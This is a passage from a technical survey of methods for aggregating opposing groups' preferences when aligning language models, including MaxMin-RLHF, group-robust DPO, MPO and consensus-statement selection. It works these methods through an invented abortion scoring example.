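Here r_u is group u's score, min_u is the lowest value among the groups, and E is the average as before. Bakker and colleagues combined scores for each candidate statement, while Chakraborty and colleagues trained on the policy-level minimum with a KL penalty. Kim and colleagues define both approaches for the whole family of rules. They recommend combining the groups' scores before averaging when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging first when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate.

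The average per-answer minimum can never exceed the policy-level minimum, which is the lower of the two groups' average scores. For any one answer, the lowest score is no higher than the supporters' score or the opponents' score, so the average of the lowest scores is no higher than either group's average. The two targets are equal only if the same group gives the lowest score to every answer that the policy writes.

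A policy can exploit the difference by mixing answers. Ignore the KL penalty and suppose that a policy gives the two-sided answer with probability q and otherwise argues against legal abortion. The group averages are:

supporters: 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q

opponents: 0.45q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.35q

Raising q increases supporters' average score and decreases opponents', so the lower of the two averages is highest where they are equal. That happens at q = 0.706, where both groups average about 0.553. A policy that always gave the evasive answer would score 0.5, and one that always gave the two-sided answer would score 0.45.

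No other mixture of the four answers raises the lower of the two group averages above 0.553. If supporters get 41% of the weight and opponents 59%, the weighted average is about 0.553 for both answers in the mixture and 0.5 or less for the other two, so no mixture can have a weighted average above 0.553. The lower group average can't exceed the weighted average, so it can't be above 0.553 either.

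So a policy that maximises the policy-level minimum never evades. It gives the two-sided answer about 71% of the time and argues against legal abortion about 29% of the time. But a supporter of legal abortion who asks once has a 29% chance of getting an answer worth only 0.2 to them, and gains nothing from the better answers other supporters received. The average per-answer minimum reflects this and is only 0.376 for the mixture. A person who asks a chatbot about abortion usually reads one answer, so Kim and colleagues' criterion favours combining the scores answer by answer, but doing so with the minimum brings back the evasive answer.

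Multiplying the group averages instead of taking the lower one causes a milder version of this problem. The best policy then gives the two-sided answer about 94% of the time and an answer against legal abortion about 6% of the time. With an average across groups, the order of the two steps makes no difference, and the best policy always gives the two-sided answer.

A policy can also score well by favoring different groups on different topics, because the policy-level averages cover all prompts. Suppose the same two groups gave the same scores to four corresponding answers about gun control. A policy that argued the first group's side on abortion and the second group's side on guns would average 0.55 with the first group and 0.5 with the second. Every answer it wrote would be one-sided, but its policy-level minimum of 0.5 would be higher than the 0.45 of a policy that gave two-sided answers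 on both topics.

This possibility complicates an example that Zhong and colleagues use to argue for separate reward models. Half the population scores three options 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. A single model fitted to the pooled comparisons can't distinguish the options, but with separate scores, the product and the minimum are both highest for the middle option, which each half scores 0.5. Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. A policy that chose randomly between the two extremes would also give each half an average of 0.5, so it would tie with the middle option. The result is also the same whether the middle option presents both sides or evades the question, because the scores don't measure coverage.

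### Why the groups' scores may not be comparable

The calculations so far assume that a score of 0.5 from supporters means the same as a score of 0.5 from opponents. Bakker and colleagues explicitly made this assumption for simplicity. But the zero point of each group's reward model is arbitrary, so any constant could be added to one group's scores.

If the constant is 0.2 and the group is the opponents, their score for the evasive answer becomes 0.7 and their score for the two-sided answer becomes 0.65. The minimum is still 0.5 for the evasive answer, now because of supporters, but rises from 0.45 to 0.65 for the two-sided answer, which wins. All the averages rise by 0.1, so their ranking stays the same. With other constants, any of the four answers can have the highest minimum:

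| Constant added to opponents' scores | Answer with the highest minimum |
|---|---|
| Below −0.3 | Argues against legal abortion |
| −0.3 to 0.05 | Evasive |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | Two-sided |
| Above 0.5 | Argues for legal abortion |

The rule protects whichever group looks worse off, so it favours opponents when the constant added to their scores is low and supporters when it is high. No comparison by either group could show which constant is right. The policy-level minimum has the same weakness, although its best mixture changes gradually with the constant. For example, adding 0.2 to opponents' scores raises the share of two-sided answers from 71% to 94%.

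The product is less sensitive. The two-sided answer keeps the highest product when opponents' scores rise by 0.2, but the answer for legal abortion overtakes it when they rise by 0.7. Adding the same constant to both groups' scores can also affect the comparison. Adding 10 to every score in Halpern and colleagues' example changes the products from 4 and 3 to 144 and 143. A large enough constant makes the product behave almost like the average. Zhong and colleagues need such a constant to keep all their scores positive. They note that different constants may lead to different policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant they fixed.

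Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that a reward model's scores can shift by a different amount for every prompt without affecting its predictions, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. These arbitrary shifts could make opponents look dissatisfied with answers about abortion and satisfied with answers about gun control. The policy-level minimum averages the shifts into one number per group, whereas the per-answer minimum depends on each shift.

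The average avoids this problem but depends on the size of each group's unit. Doubling opponents' scores gives the answer against legal abortion the highest average, 0.9, ahead of 0.8 for the two-sided answer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives every group the same unit in the sense that a given gap between scores always predicts the same split of choices. But the size of a group's gaps then depends on how consistently it chooses, so careless choices and internal division both reduce its influence on the average.

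Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts rules by what they require to be comparable between people. Adding up welfare requires comparable units, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, but not comparable levels. Maximising the minimum requires comparable levels, so that it makes sense to call one person worse off than another. If neither levels nor units are comparable and there are more than two options, the only rule that meets a standard list of conditions is dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement, and show that choosing a suitable unit determines each person's utilities up to an added constant. That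 is enough to average utilities but not to maximise the minimum. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's (2024) *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, the choice of rule within the family also depends mostly on which comparisons are meaningful.

For rewards learned from comparisons, the rules differ as follows:

| Rule | Effect of adding a constant to one group's scores | Effect of multiplying one group's scores |
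|---|---|---|
| Average | None on the ranking | Can change the ranking |
| Product | Can change the ranking | None on the ranking |
| Minimum | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |

The product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each group but no common unit.

When developers don't know which group each rater belongs to, one choice per person can be too little to separate the groups. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which two comparisons per person were enough, under mild conditions, to identify the types of people in the population. A developer could then apply any rule in the family, but would still need a way to compare one type's scores with another's.

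### Putting the groups on one scale

The simplest remedy is to rescale each group's scores so that its least preferred answer gets 0 and its favourite gets 1. This assumes that both groups care equally about the difference between their best and worst answers, so a group with little at stake would count as much as one with a great deal at stake. Rescaling changes little in the abortion example, where the evasive answer still has the highest minimum score, at 0.43 compared with 0.42 for the next best answer.

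Rescaling also makes the result depend on which answers are in the set. Suppose a developer adds a fifth answer that supporters score 0.2 and opponents score 0. Nobody would choose it, but it extends the opponents' range down, which raises their rescaled score for the two-sided answer from 0.42 to 0.56. The two-sided answer then beats the evasive one by 0.56 to 0.43. In practice, one offensive answer in the sample could have this effect.

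A second way to normalise is to make the groups' averages equal. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, require every reward to have the same average under a known base policy. Their rewards represent separate objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, but they treat group rewards as a special case. If the base policy gives the four abortion answers equally often, supporters average 0.575 and opponents 0.4875. Adding 0.0875 to opponents' scores makes the averages equal, and the two-sided answer then wins by 0.54 to 0.5. The first normalisation favoured the evasive answer, so two reasonable normalisations of the same scores lead to different answers.

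Equalising the averages assumes that the base policy serves both groups equally well. Suppose the base policy argues for legal abortion 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other answers. Supporters then average 0.86 and opponents 0.24, so equalising the averages adds 0.62 to each of the opponents' scores. The answer for legal abortion now has the highest minimum, 0.82, although opponents like it least. Maximising the minimum score, which is meant to protect the worst-off group, would therefore preserve the base policy's bias against that group.

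Mukherjee and colleagues leave out the undetermined constants, so each group's reward is only its weighted sum of an answer's features. This makes the groups' rewards comparable within their model, but the zero point of each reward then depends on how the language model represents text. Shifting all the features by a fixed amount would add a different constant to each group's rewards without changing any predicted choice.

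Approval rates offer a more natural zero and unit. If an answer's score is the share of a group's members who approve of it, the minimum is the approval rate in the less satisfied group. Comparing these rates assumes that members of different groups have the same threshold for approval. The score also counts reluctant approval as much as enthusiastic approval. Rules that count the people on one side of a threshold need less comparability between people than most rules do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that counts the people whose welfare is below zero, which requires only that zero mean the same for everyone.

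An evasive answer could score very well if raters are asked whether they object to it, but should score badly if they are asked whether it presents their side's reasons fairly. A developer could therefore get opposite results from the same people and the same rule for combining their scores, and would need to decide which kind of approval to seek before collecting any data.

Another remedy is to measure each answer's gain over a baseline for each group, then multiply the groups' gains. Subtracting the baseline removes the added constant, and multiplying makes the groups' units irrelevant, so neither change in the table above affects which answer has the highest product. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves that rescaling one party's utilities doesn't affect which option has the highest product of gains when the baseline is each party's average over all options.

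But the result now depends on the choice of baseline, as it previously depended on the constants. If each group's baseline is its least preferred answer, the rule picks the two-sided answer, which has gains of 0.5 and 0.25. If the baseline is the evasive answer, the rule keeps that answer, because every other answer makes one group worse off. The two-sided answer, for example, gives opponents a gain of −0.05. If the baseline is the average over all four answers, no single answer leaves both groups better off, but a mixture can. The best mixture gives the two-sided answer 82% of the time and argues against legal abortion the other 18%.

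Wang and colleagues use a softer version. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and add up the following reward over the reward models:

log σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y_ref))

Here y_ref is the reference answer, and σ converts the score gap into the Bradley–Terry probability that someone prefers y to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product is the probability that y beats the reference in every judgement, provided the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer. For two groups, this would be the chance that a random supporter and a random opponent both prefer y.

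The formula gives little credit for improving a score that is already high. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw rewards produces a tie. The transformed rewards favour the first answer, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, and an AI judge found that it improved both together more than adding the raw rewards did. They didn't test it on groups with opposing views.

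For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal, such as a statement that the model can't answer. For abortion, the reference could be an evasive answer. Suppose that 0.1 on the invented scale equals one Bradley–Terry point. About 88% of supporters and 38% of opponents would then prefer the two-sided answer to the evasive one. The product is 0.33, so the two-sided answer scores higher than the evasive answer, which gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when compared with itself. Unlike the product of gains, this formula lets a strong preference in one group outweigh a mild dislike in the other. It assumes that the groups' choices are equally consistent, because the probabilities depend on the size of the score gaps.

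Subtracting a baseline can also discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this across prompts rather than groups. They used 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, and people had rated each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They selected the top 30% with reward models, then selected again after subtracting each prompt's average score on separately generated reference answers. The subtraction didn't change the ranking of answers to any one prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models, because it hid that some prompts had better answers than others. Subtracting a group's baseline could similarly hide that a model serves that group badly.

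Developers can preserve such information by collecting ratings as well as comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers' ratings. The larger of these models selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by an otherwise identical model trained only on the differences. But it was slightly less accurate at identifying which of two answers to the same prompt people had rated higher (75.3% against 76.1%).

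Bakker and colleagues could have done something similar for people who disagree, because their participants rated agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. But they converted the ratings into pairs before training, so ratings of 7 and 6 supplied the same information as ratings of 2 and 1. Keeping the ratings would have shown which participants were dissatisfied with both statements, but it would also have required assuming that a 2 meant the same level of disagreement on both sides.

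## Training against the worst-off group

To train a policy for the worst-off group, developers have to keep checking which group that is. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, has this objective:

maximise over π: min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the policy-level minimum and the second is the usual KL penalty. Once every group has a reward model, training repeats three steps:

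1. Have the current policy answer a set of prompts, score the answers with every group's reward model, and average each group's scores.
2. Pick the group with the lowest average.
3. Adjust the policy to raise that group's average reward, minus the KL penalty.

The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect the choice in step 2. Step 3 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. Step 3 doesn't use the other groups' rewards, so if an update harms another group, training doesn't correct the harm until a later round in which that group is the worst off.

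### Why the protected group keeps changing

Take the mixed policy from the abortion example, which gives the two-sided answer with probability q and otherwise argues against legal abortion. Supporters average 0.2 + 0.5q and opponents average 0.8 − 0.35q. Suppose that each round moves q by 0.1 in the direction that the worst-off group prefers:

| Round | q | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Worst-off group |
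|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.625 | Supporters |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.590 | Supporters |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.555 | Supporters |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.520 | Opponents |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.555 | Supporters |

From then on, q alternates between 0.7 and 0.8, and the lower average alternates between 0.55 and 0.52 without settling at its maximum of about 0.553. If each round moves q by only 0.01, the lower average stays closer to that maximum, between 0.550 and 0.552.

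Ordinary training has less of this problem because the reward usually flattens near its peak, so the steps shrink. The lower of two averages has a sharp peak. Supporters' average rises by 0.5 per unit of q up to the peak, and opponents' average falls by 0.35 per unit beyond it. If the size of each step follows these slopes, a policy that stays near the peak must take about 41% of its steps for supporters and 59% for opponents, so that the steps balance (0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59 × 0.35). Alternating between the groups therefore has much the same effect as training on a weighted sum of their rewards, without having to choose the weights in advance.

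Sampling errors make the alternation less regular. At q = 0.7, supporters are worse off by only 0.005. An estimate of that difference from 64 answers has a standard error of about 0.05, so step 2 would pick the wrong group about 46% of the time. Near the peak, such mistakes do little harm because the groups are almost equally well off. Switching also causes a problem for PPO, which usually trains another network to predict the expected reward. After each switch, that network still predicts the previous group's reward.

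Chakraborty and colleagues don't discuss alternation or prove that their policy converges. Their algorithm returns the policy from the last round, so the group that policy favours can depend on when training stops.

Training can also fail to alternate between the groups when it should. If the arbitrary zero point of opponents' reward model lowered their scores by more than 0.6, opponents would appear worse off at every q. Every round would then train the policy to raise opponents' scores, and it would end up always arguing against legal abortion.

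### What MaxMin-RLHF achieved

The first experiment, published in 2024, used the film-review task again with GPT-2, a small and already old model. Training on a single pooled reward had satisfied the 80% of simulated raters who wanted positive reviews but not the 20% who wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

These preferences were easy to reconcile because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so a short positive review fully satisfied both groups. An equally weighted sum of the two groups' rewards would have favoured the same reviews, but Chakraborty and colleagues compared their method only with the pooled reward and the untrained model. The experiment therefore shows that separate reward models can preserve a preference that pooling loses, but not that the worst-off rule was necessary. It also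 doesn't show that the method could reconcile opposing political views, since no answer about abortion can fully satisfy people who each want it to argue their own side.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023, and the three pairs of GPT-4-simulated groups from the test of the clustering algorithm. In the first pair, one group wanted simple answers and the other wanted expert-level ones. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted complete background information. In the third, one group wanted answers in the style of a witty close friend and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 also judged each trained policy's answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won. The ratios are the relative sizes of the two groups in the data for a single pooled reward model.

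| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

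Policies trained with a single reward model, itself trained on a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority data, served the minority in each pair worse than the untrained model did. On the third pair, the single-reward policy won 56.00% of comparisons on friendliness and 45.00% on unfriendliness, while MaxMin-RLHF won 57.78% and 55.56%.

The 10:1 row overstates the method's advantage, though, because MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size. Over the single reward trained at 1:1, which is a fairer comparison, its advantage is 8 points for expert answers and between 0.8 and 3 points for the other five preferences. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be chance. They also don't show how well the method works when one group is a real minority. SharedRep-RLHF tested this and found that MaxMin-RLHF protected very small groups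 poorly.

One policy can beat the original model on both friendliness and unfriendliness if the judge also credits other qualities. If GPT-4 had judged only these two traits, every win on friendliness would have been a loss on unfriendliness, and the two win rates would have added up to about 100%. They do so for the single reward at 10:1 in all three pairs. The win rates for MaxMin-RLHF add up to between 110% and 118%, which suggests that GPT-4 also gave it credit for something both groups valued, such as more useful content.

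The win rates don't show how the policy served both groups. It could have written some friendly answers and some unfriendly ones, like the mixture of two-sided and one-sided answers that maximises the policy-level minimum in the abortion example. For the first two pairs, it could also have served both groups with a single answer, for instance one that opens with a plain summary and then goes into technical detail. Such an answer would resemble a two-sided one. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which it did, but the published results include only averages.

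### Shifting weights gradually

Alternating between groups works like a weighted sum, so developers can instead keep a weight for each group and adjust it gradually. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues do this without reward models in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method in which a "group" is a batch of sampled answers.

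Group Robust Preference Optimization builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution of the standard objective to recover the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The policy can therefore act as its own reward model, and developers can train it directly on people's choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the person's choice.

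Ramesh and colleagues average this loss for each group and minimise the highest average. Training begins with a weight for every group and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of the group it came from by exp(η · (N/N_g) · loss), then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight and to N/N_g.

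Here η sets how fast the weights change, N is the number of comparisons in the dataset and N_g is the number from that group. The factor N/N_g corrects for small groups being drawn less often. If two groups start with equal weights, their average losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5, and η is 0.01, the weights will be about 73% and 27% after 500 steps. If the second group's loss later becomes the larger one, the weights shift back over many steps.

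Ramesh and colleagues prove a bound on the expected gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one. The bound holds when developers retrain only the model's last layer and use the average of the parameters from all the steps. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps halves it.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method treats the group whose choices the policy predicts worst as the worst off, and that may not be the group least satisfied with the policy's answers. When a group's members disagree, some of its loss can't be removed. If a group splits 60–40 on every comparison, even perfect predictions have an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90–10. The weights would keep moving towards the more divided group even when the policy could not reduce that group's loss any further.

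For opposing groups, a more important difference is that the prompt identifies the group. The policy can therefore give supporters and opponents of legal abortion different answers, and the answer given to one group need not lower the other's reward. Ramesh and colleagues show that applying the worst-off rule when maximising the reward then makes no difference, because the best policy for each group's prompts is the same with or without the rule. The rule matters only when fitting the preferences. The resulting model is closer to a steerable model that serves every group reasonably well than to one whose single answer opposing groups accept.

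In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both plain DPO and a version that only corrected for group size. It helped most when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are the same size and their preferences are equally hard to learn. They also warn that protecting the worst-off group often makes the average or the best-off group worse off.

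### Combining policies after training

Developers can also train a separate policy for each group and combine the finished policies. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show that the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is a weighted product:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_1(y | x)^λ₁ · π_2(y | x)^λ₂ · …

Each π_k is a policy trained on one reward, and the weights λ_k add up to one. The product form follows from the exact solution that DPO uses, since multiplying exponentials adds the rewards inside them. The product suppresses answers that any policy with a substantial weight would almost never give.

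To find weights that protect the worst-off group, MPO starts with equal weights and samples answers from the starting model. It then adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of the products, measured before the products are rescaled into probabilities. This requires no further reinforcement learning, but developers have to keep every policy in memory and find new weights whenever they add an objective.

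MPO also deals with the arbitrary zero points of the rewards, by subtracting the following from each one:

β · log E_ref[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

E_ref is the average over answers from the starting model. The subtracted amount is the best result that a policy trained only for that group could achieve after the KL penalty. Subtracting it leaves the negative of the group's alignment gap, which Chakraborty and colleagues used in their impossibility result. MPO therefore minimises the largest alignment gap of any group. Adding a constant to a group's scores no longer matters, although multiplying them by one still does.

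In the abortion example, suppose again that the starting policy gives all four answers equally often and that β is 0.1. MPO then gives a weight of about 0.46 to the supporters' policy and 0.54 to the opponents'. The combined policy gives the two-sided answer 35% of the time, argues for each side 23% of the time and evades 18% of the time. It treats the groups evenly, but nearly half of its answers are still one-sided.

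The researchers tested MPO on separate objectives rather than groups of people. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. AI judges then compared the combined policy with the starting model. The table gives the lowest win rate across the three objectives. Reward Soups is an earlier method that averages the trained models' parameters.

| Method | Weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) | Strong KL penalty (β = 0.5) |
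|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO did best in both cases, but with the weak penalty every method did worse than the starting model on at least one objective. Wang and colleagues trained MPO's policies directly on preference data but used ready-made reward models for MaxMin-RLHF, so MPO's advantage might come partly from that data rather than from how it combines objectives.

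Xiong and Singh set a target for the groups' rewards and reset the groups' weights in every round according to how far the policy falls short of it. For the worst-off rule, the target is a minimum reward c for every group. If c is 0.6 and two groups average 0.50 and 0.55, their shortfalls are 0.10 and 0.05, so the groups get two thirds and one third of the weight in the next round. MaxMin-RLHF would give the first group all the weight. Each round only has to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, which developers can do by combining already trained policies, as in MPO.

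The result depends on the target. If no policy can reach the target, the method minimises the distance to it, which isn't the same as raising the lowest average. With the invented abortion scores and no KL penalty, a target of 0.553 produces two-sided answers 71% of the time, the same as the policy-level minimum. An unreachable target of 1 raises the share of two-sided answers to 89% but lowers opponents' average to 0.49.

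Xiong and Singh compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF on Llama 2 7B, using seven rounds, and the results were mixed. When they trained for harmlessness and humour, the lower of the two rewards was 1.097 with their method and 1.146 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF. They also tested two "groups", which were formulas for combining the objectives rather than people. In seven of ten tests, their method finished closer to the groups' shared target than a modified MaxMin-RLHF, whose distances from the target ranged from 0.12 to 1.34.

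### Selecting training pairs by the lowest score

All these methods work with averages over many answers, but in *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply the minimum to individual answers. They have a model write eight candidate replies at each point in a conversation, prompting it to focus on the task for some and on rapport for others. An AI judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 on two objectives. The researchers rank the replies by the lower of their two scores, breaking ties by the total, and pair the highest-ranked reply as preferred with the lowest-ranked as rejected. They drop pairs whose lower scores differ by less than 0.25 and train on the rest with ordinary DPO.

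The experiments tested MINT on emotional-support conversations, where the objectives were practical help and emotional warmth, and on price negotiations, where the objectives were a good deal for the seller and a warm tone. The table gives average scores for single replies in conversations held back from training.

| Task | Replies | Lower score before | Lower score after | Gap between scores before | Gap between scores after |
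|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 406 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Negotiation | 103 | 0.583 | 0.657 | 0.177 | 0.135 |

In the emotional-support task, the score for practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the score for warmth rose from 0.47 to 0.71. The gap between them narrowed because warmth improved more.

The benefit didn't always last through whole conversations with a simulated partner. In emotional support, MINT's lead over the fine-tuned model it started from was 0.235 on the first reply and averaged 0.145 over ten. But compared with the original model, before any fine-tuning, MINT had no advantage on average over five replies and was slightly behind over the whole conversation. In negotiation, the lead shrank from 0.077 on the first reply to 0.001 over eight. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is.

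It is unclear how much of the gain comes from using the minimum score. The same AI judge selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the model may have learned that judge's preferences. The researchers also report no results for pairs selected by total score. A reply that is bad on both objectives also has a low minimum, so many of the pairs may have taught the model to write better replies overall.

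The two scores in MINT could come from two groups instead of two objectives. With the invented abortion scores, the evasive answer has the highest minimum, at 0.5. The two one-sided answers tie for the lowest, at 0.2, and the one against legal abortion has the lower total, so the training pair would teach the model to prefer evading the question to arguing against legal abortion. The two-sided answer, with a minimum of 0.45, wouldn't appear in the pair. Selecting by the geometric mean would make the two-sided answer the preferred one. Tu and colleagues describe this option as part of the same family of rules but didn't test it.

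### Training on survey answers from different countries

Two experiments used the opinions of real groups, in both cases countries. Both drew on the same collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other subjects.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2B on answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the country's most common one and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' implied rewards, which discourages the policy from becoming overconfident. Over five runs, Group Robust Preference Optimization had a lower worst-country loss than the same training without group weights, and ranked the worst-served country's answers more accurately.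 It shifted weight towards the two countries whose preferred answers the model had been worst at identifying before this training.

The policy never had to find one answer for both Nigeria and Japan, because the prompt named the country. Using only each country's most common answer also hid disagreement within that country.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, required a single answer for all the countries in the survey. They used federated training, in which each group's data stays on its own computer. A central server had the policy answer questions and sent the answers to each country's computer, which scored them with a small model fitted to real people's survey responses from that country. The server then combined the scores and trained the policy.

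The policy, a small Gemma 2 model, had to predict how a typical group would divide its choices among the options, or rank the options from most to least popular. The researchers compared four ways of combining the countries' scores for each question: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries whose scores have been low so far, but switches to the plain average when the countries' scores are similar enough.

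The choice of rule often made little difference. When Srewa and colleagues trained on one measure of similarity between the predicted and actual shares, all four rules led to the same average error on another measure (0.05) and the same error for the worst-served country (0.06). Even the maximum, which considers only the most satisfied country, did as well as the minimum. The countries' opinions may have been too similar for the rule to matter. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

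Rankings produced larger differences. One measure gives credit for each option in the correct position, with more credit for the top positions, and runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for policies trained on that measure:

| Rule | Average across countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

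Training on the minimum did worst even for the worst-served country, and training on the plain average did best. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country, but in its results table that figure is the average across countries. The differences of 0.01 to 0.03 in the last column are too small to establish which rule is best, but they do show that training on the minimum doesn't guarantee the highest minimum. This may be because it uses only one country's score for each answer, which gives the policy less information to learn from.

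Countries differ from opposing ideological groups, whose members often answer a question with the other side's views in mind. None of these experiments trained one policy on the combined rewards of real political opponents. Zhao and colleagues used real survey answers from Democrats and Republicans but trained a separate model for each party. Multiple-choice surveys also can't show whether a policy would become evasive, because the policy only ranks or weighs fixed options and never has to explain either side's reasons.

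## Choosing consensus statements by predicted agreement

Evasion is easier to study when a model writes free text. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues had a language model write *consensus statements*, short texts that everyone in a small group is meant to endorse despite their differing views. The members were real people who rated statements about their own disagreements.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF and its successors, the method combines scores predicted for individuals rather than for demographic or ideological groups. It also uses the combined score only to pick the best of several drafts, not to train the policy.

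### From written opinions to a chosen statement

The study involved 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, divided into 746 groups. They discussed policy questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The researchers had removed any question that seemed likely to attract extremist views or discriminatory language, so the most explosive topics were missing. Each round went as follows:

1. Every member of a group of four or five rated a one-sided "position statement", such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich", and wrote a short paragraph giving their own opinion.
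2. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, received the question and the opinions and drafted 16 consensus statements.
3. A reward model received the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and predicted how much that person would agree with the draft. It repeated this for every person and every draft, which makes 80 predictions for a group of five.
4. A welfare function, the economists' name for an aggregation rule, combined the predictions for each draft. The main tests used the average.
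5. The group saw the draft with the highest combined score, along with statements from rival models, and rated each one from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

Because the reward model takes a written opinion as input, it can make predictions for people who were not in its training data, without knowing their age or party. This also avoids the problem of divided groups, since people who disagree with their party are represented by what they wrote.

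The researchers trained the reward model on 10,434 pairs of statements, excluding any pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. Some statements left out the opinions of one or two group members, who weren't told. The reward model therefore also learned how people react to a statement that leaves out their opinions.

The researchers trained the drafting model separately, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the drafts would take varied stances for the selection step to choose between. But the participants' instructions said that a high-quality statement should justify its position on the question. That definition counts against evasive statements, and probably also against two-sided ones that take no position.

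Selecting drafts lets developers change the welfare function without retraining anything. But if only one draft in 100 were properly two-sided, 85% of batches of 16 would contain none.

### How much agreement selection added

Participants preferred the selected statements to ones from prompted but not fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the best selected statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time, although group members had not written their opinions as compromises.

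On about half of the questions, at least one group member took the opposite side from the rest on the position statement. The researchers called these questions divisive, and the table gives two results for them. A consensus statement had unanimous support if every member at least somewhat agreed with it.

| Model | Statements less divisive than the position statement | Rounds with a unanimously supported statement |
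|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, single draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The first column is an easy test. The position statements took a strong stance on purpose, so almost any milder text could be less divisive, and more than half of the untrained model's statements were. The second column is a harder test, but the untrained model still passed it in a third of rounds. The full method raised that share by seven percentage points.

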